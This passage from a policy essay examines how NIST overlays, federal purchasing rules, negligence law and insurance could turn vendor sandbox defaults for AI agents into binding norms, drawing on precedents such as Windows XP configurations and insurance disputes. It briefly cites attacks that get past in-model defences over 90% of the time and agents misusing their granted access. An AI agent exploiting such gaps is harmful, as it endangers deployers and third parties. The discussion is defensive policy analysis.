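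NIST has not yet finished the agent controls that a law could cite. As of 20 October 2026, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed single agents and groups of agents only as proposed use cases. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system.

**Government purchasing.** In 2007 the White House budget office told federal agencies to put a common security configuration on their Windows XP and Vista computers. The configuration drew heavily on Microsoft's security guides, though Microsoft hadn't shipped Windows with those settings. Agencies also had to make software suppliers certify that their products worked under the configuration and that ordinary users could run them without administrator rights. A supplier whose program needed those rights had to change it or risk losing federal customers. Microsoft's recommendations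 thus became a condition of federal sales for other companies.

The same could happen quickly with AI agents. Federal agencies must already apply controls from NIST's catalogue, so a finished overlay for agents would fit into a system they already use. Until the overlay is finished, an agency can require a sandbox in its own contracts, but it has no common federal agent configuration from NIST to copy.

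In negligence cases, courts ask what a reasonably careful firm would have done. Common practice is evidence of that, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though many other owners didn't carry them either. A deployer who kept a popular but careless default could be held liable for the same reason.

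A 2018 Ohio law explicitly links legal protection to voluntary standards. It gives a company a defence to certain lawsuits over a data breach if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

The closest AI case involved a chatbot that only gave information, rather than an agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision didn't depend on permissions or on how other companies set theirs. In a case about harm caused by an agent, a court would have to decide whether a careful firm would have used a sandbox, and the joint guidance of May 2026 would be obvious evidence.

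**Insurance.** In 2015 the insurer Columbia Casualty sued Cottage Health, a California hospital group, to recover money it had paid after a data breach. It argued that Cottage hadn't kept up the precautions described in its insurance application, which included replacing factory default settings. The court dismissed the suit without ruling on that argument, because the two sides hadn't first tried to settle as the policy required. In 2022 Travelers sued a customer that had wrongly stated how widely it used multi-factor authentication, an extra login step. The customer agreed to cancel its policy.

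An early example with agents is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that ties insurance for agents to audits against its own standard, AIUC-1, which covers unauthorised actions and unsafe use of tools. AIUC-1 is an insurer's standard, not one vendor's default, but the easiest way for a customer to satisfy an auditor could be to keep a well-known sandbox switched on. An insurer of agents might therefore want customers to keep the factory settings, which Cottage's insurer wanted replaced.

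Insurance is also likely to be the fastest of these routes. An insurer can add a question about sandboxes to its next renewal form, while a standard, a purchasing rule or a court judgment usually takes years.

### What deployers gain and lose

Firms with no security staff gain the most from a good default that everyone has to keep. Microsoft began turning on multi-factor authentication by default for new business customers in 2019, so they got the protection without having to hire anyone or learn how to set it up. In 2022 it extended these defaults to existing customers with about 60 million accounts, and reported that organisations already using them had 80% less compromise than its customers overall. Those organisations weren't a random sample, so the defaults may not explain the whole difference.

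A secure default could become the norm for agents too. Codex provides a sandbox by default, and a purchasing rule or an insurance form could soon lead other makers to include one. Safer defaults also protect people who never chose the agent, such as those whose emails it can read. These people have no contract with its maker and can't change its settings.

The rule could fix one design in place. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that several companies, including the search company Perplexity and the security company CrowdStrike, asked NIST for at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model. Other commenters cited attacks that got past defences inside models more than 90% of the time. The evidence supports this request, but a standard based on it would also benefit companies that sell such layers. Claude Code's makers would have to either argue that a classifier is enough or turn on their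 sandbox.

The choice of sandbox also matters commercially. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, asked NIST to favour virtual machines over containers for a sound technical reason: containers share the host's kernel. If virtual machines became a requirement, Docker's current sandboxes would comply, but agents that use only the process isolation in Windows would not. Small developers might find virtual machines too expensive, and a trade group for app makers warned NIST against assuming that everyone has the resources of a giant cloud company.

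Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that one company could currently dictate the result, because the comments came from firms at many layers and no layer is concentrated enough. Their argument is more convincing for runtimes than for models, where a few suppliers dominate. Wallsten and Oh Lam worry more about the standard itself, because other firms will have to build to whichever system NIST chooses for identifying agents, and the company that designed it will have a lasting advantage.

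Official standards at least give opponents a chance to object. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received over 600 formal responses to its paper on agent identity. Even web certificate lifetimes went to a recorded vote. Claude Code's users had no comparable process before auto mode became the default. If insurers then treat a vendor's default as normal care, that default gains much of the force of a standard, even though nobody had to answer objections to it. Public comment does favor companies with policy staff, which can respond more easily than small deployers.

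Rules can also outlast the advice behind them. In 2003 Bill Burr, then a manager at NIST, wrote guidance that encouraged companies to require complicated passwords and regular password changes. People responded by choosing predictable passwords, and NIST dropped both recommendations in 2017. Years later, the payment card industry's rules still required a change every 90 days. Agents are changing much faster than passwords did, so a sandbox setting written into contracts in 2027 could be out of date before the contracts end.

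A firm that meets the rule may also stop looking for other dangers. The retailer Target passed a payment card security assessment in September 2013, weeks before attackers began stealing the details of about 40 million cards. A deployer could make the same mistake by relying only on a certified sandbox, which doesn't stop an agent from misusing the access it has.

Regulators can reduce the risk of locking in one design by requiring a result. For example, a rule might allow an agent to contact only addresses its deployer has approved. OpenShell, Docker and Codex could each meet that requirement in their own way, and a better method could replace all three without a new law. But authorities would have to test products rather than look for a named feature, which costs more. California's password law is a compromise. It gives makers two simple ways to comply on passwords, while its general requirement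 is a "reasonable" level of security.
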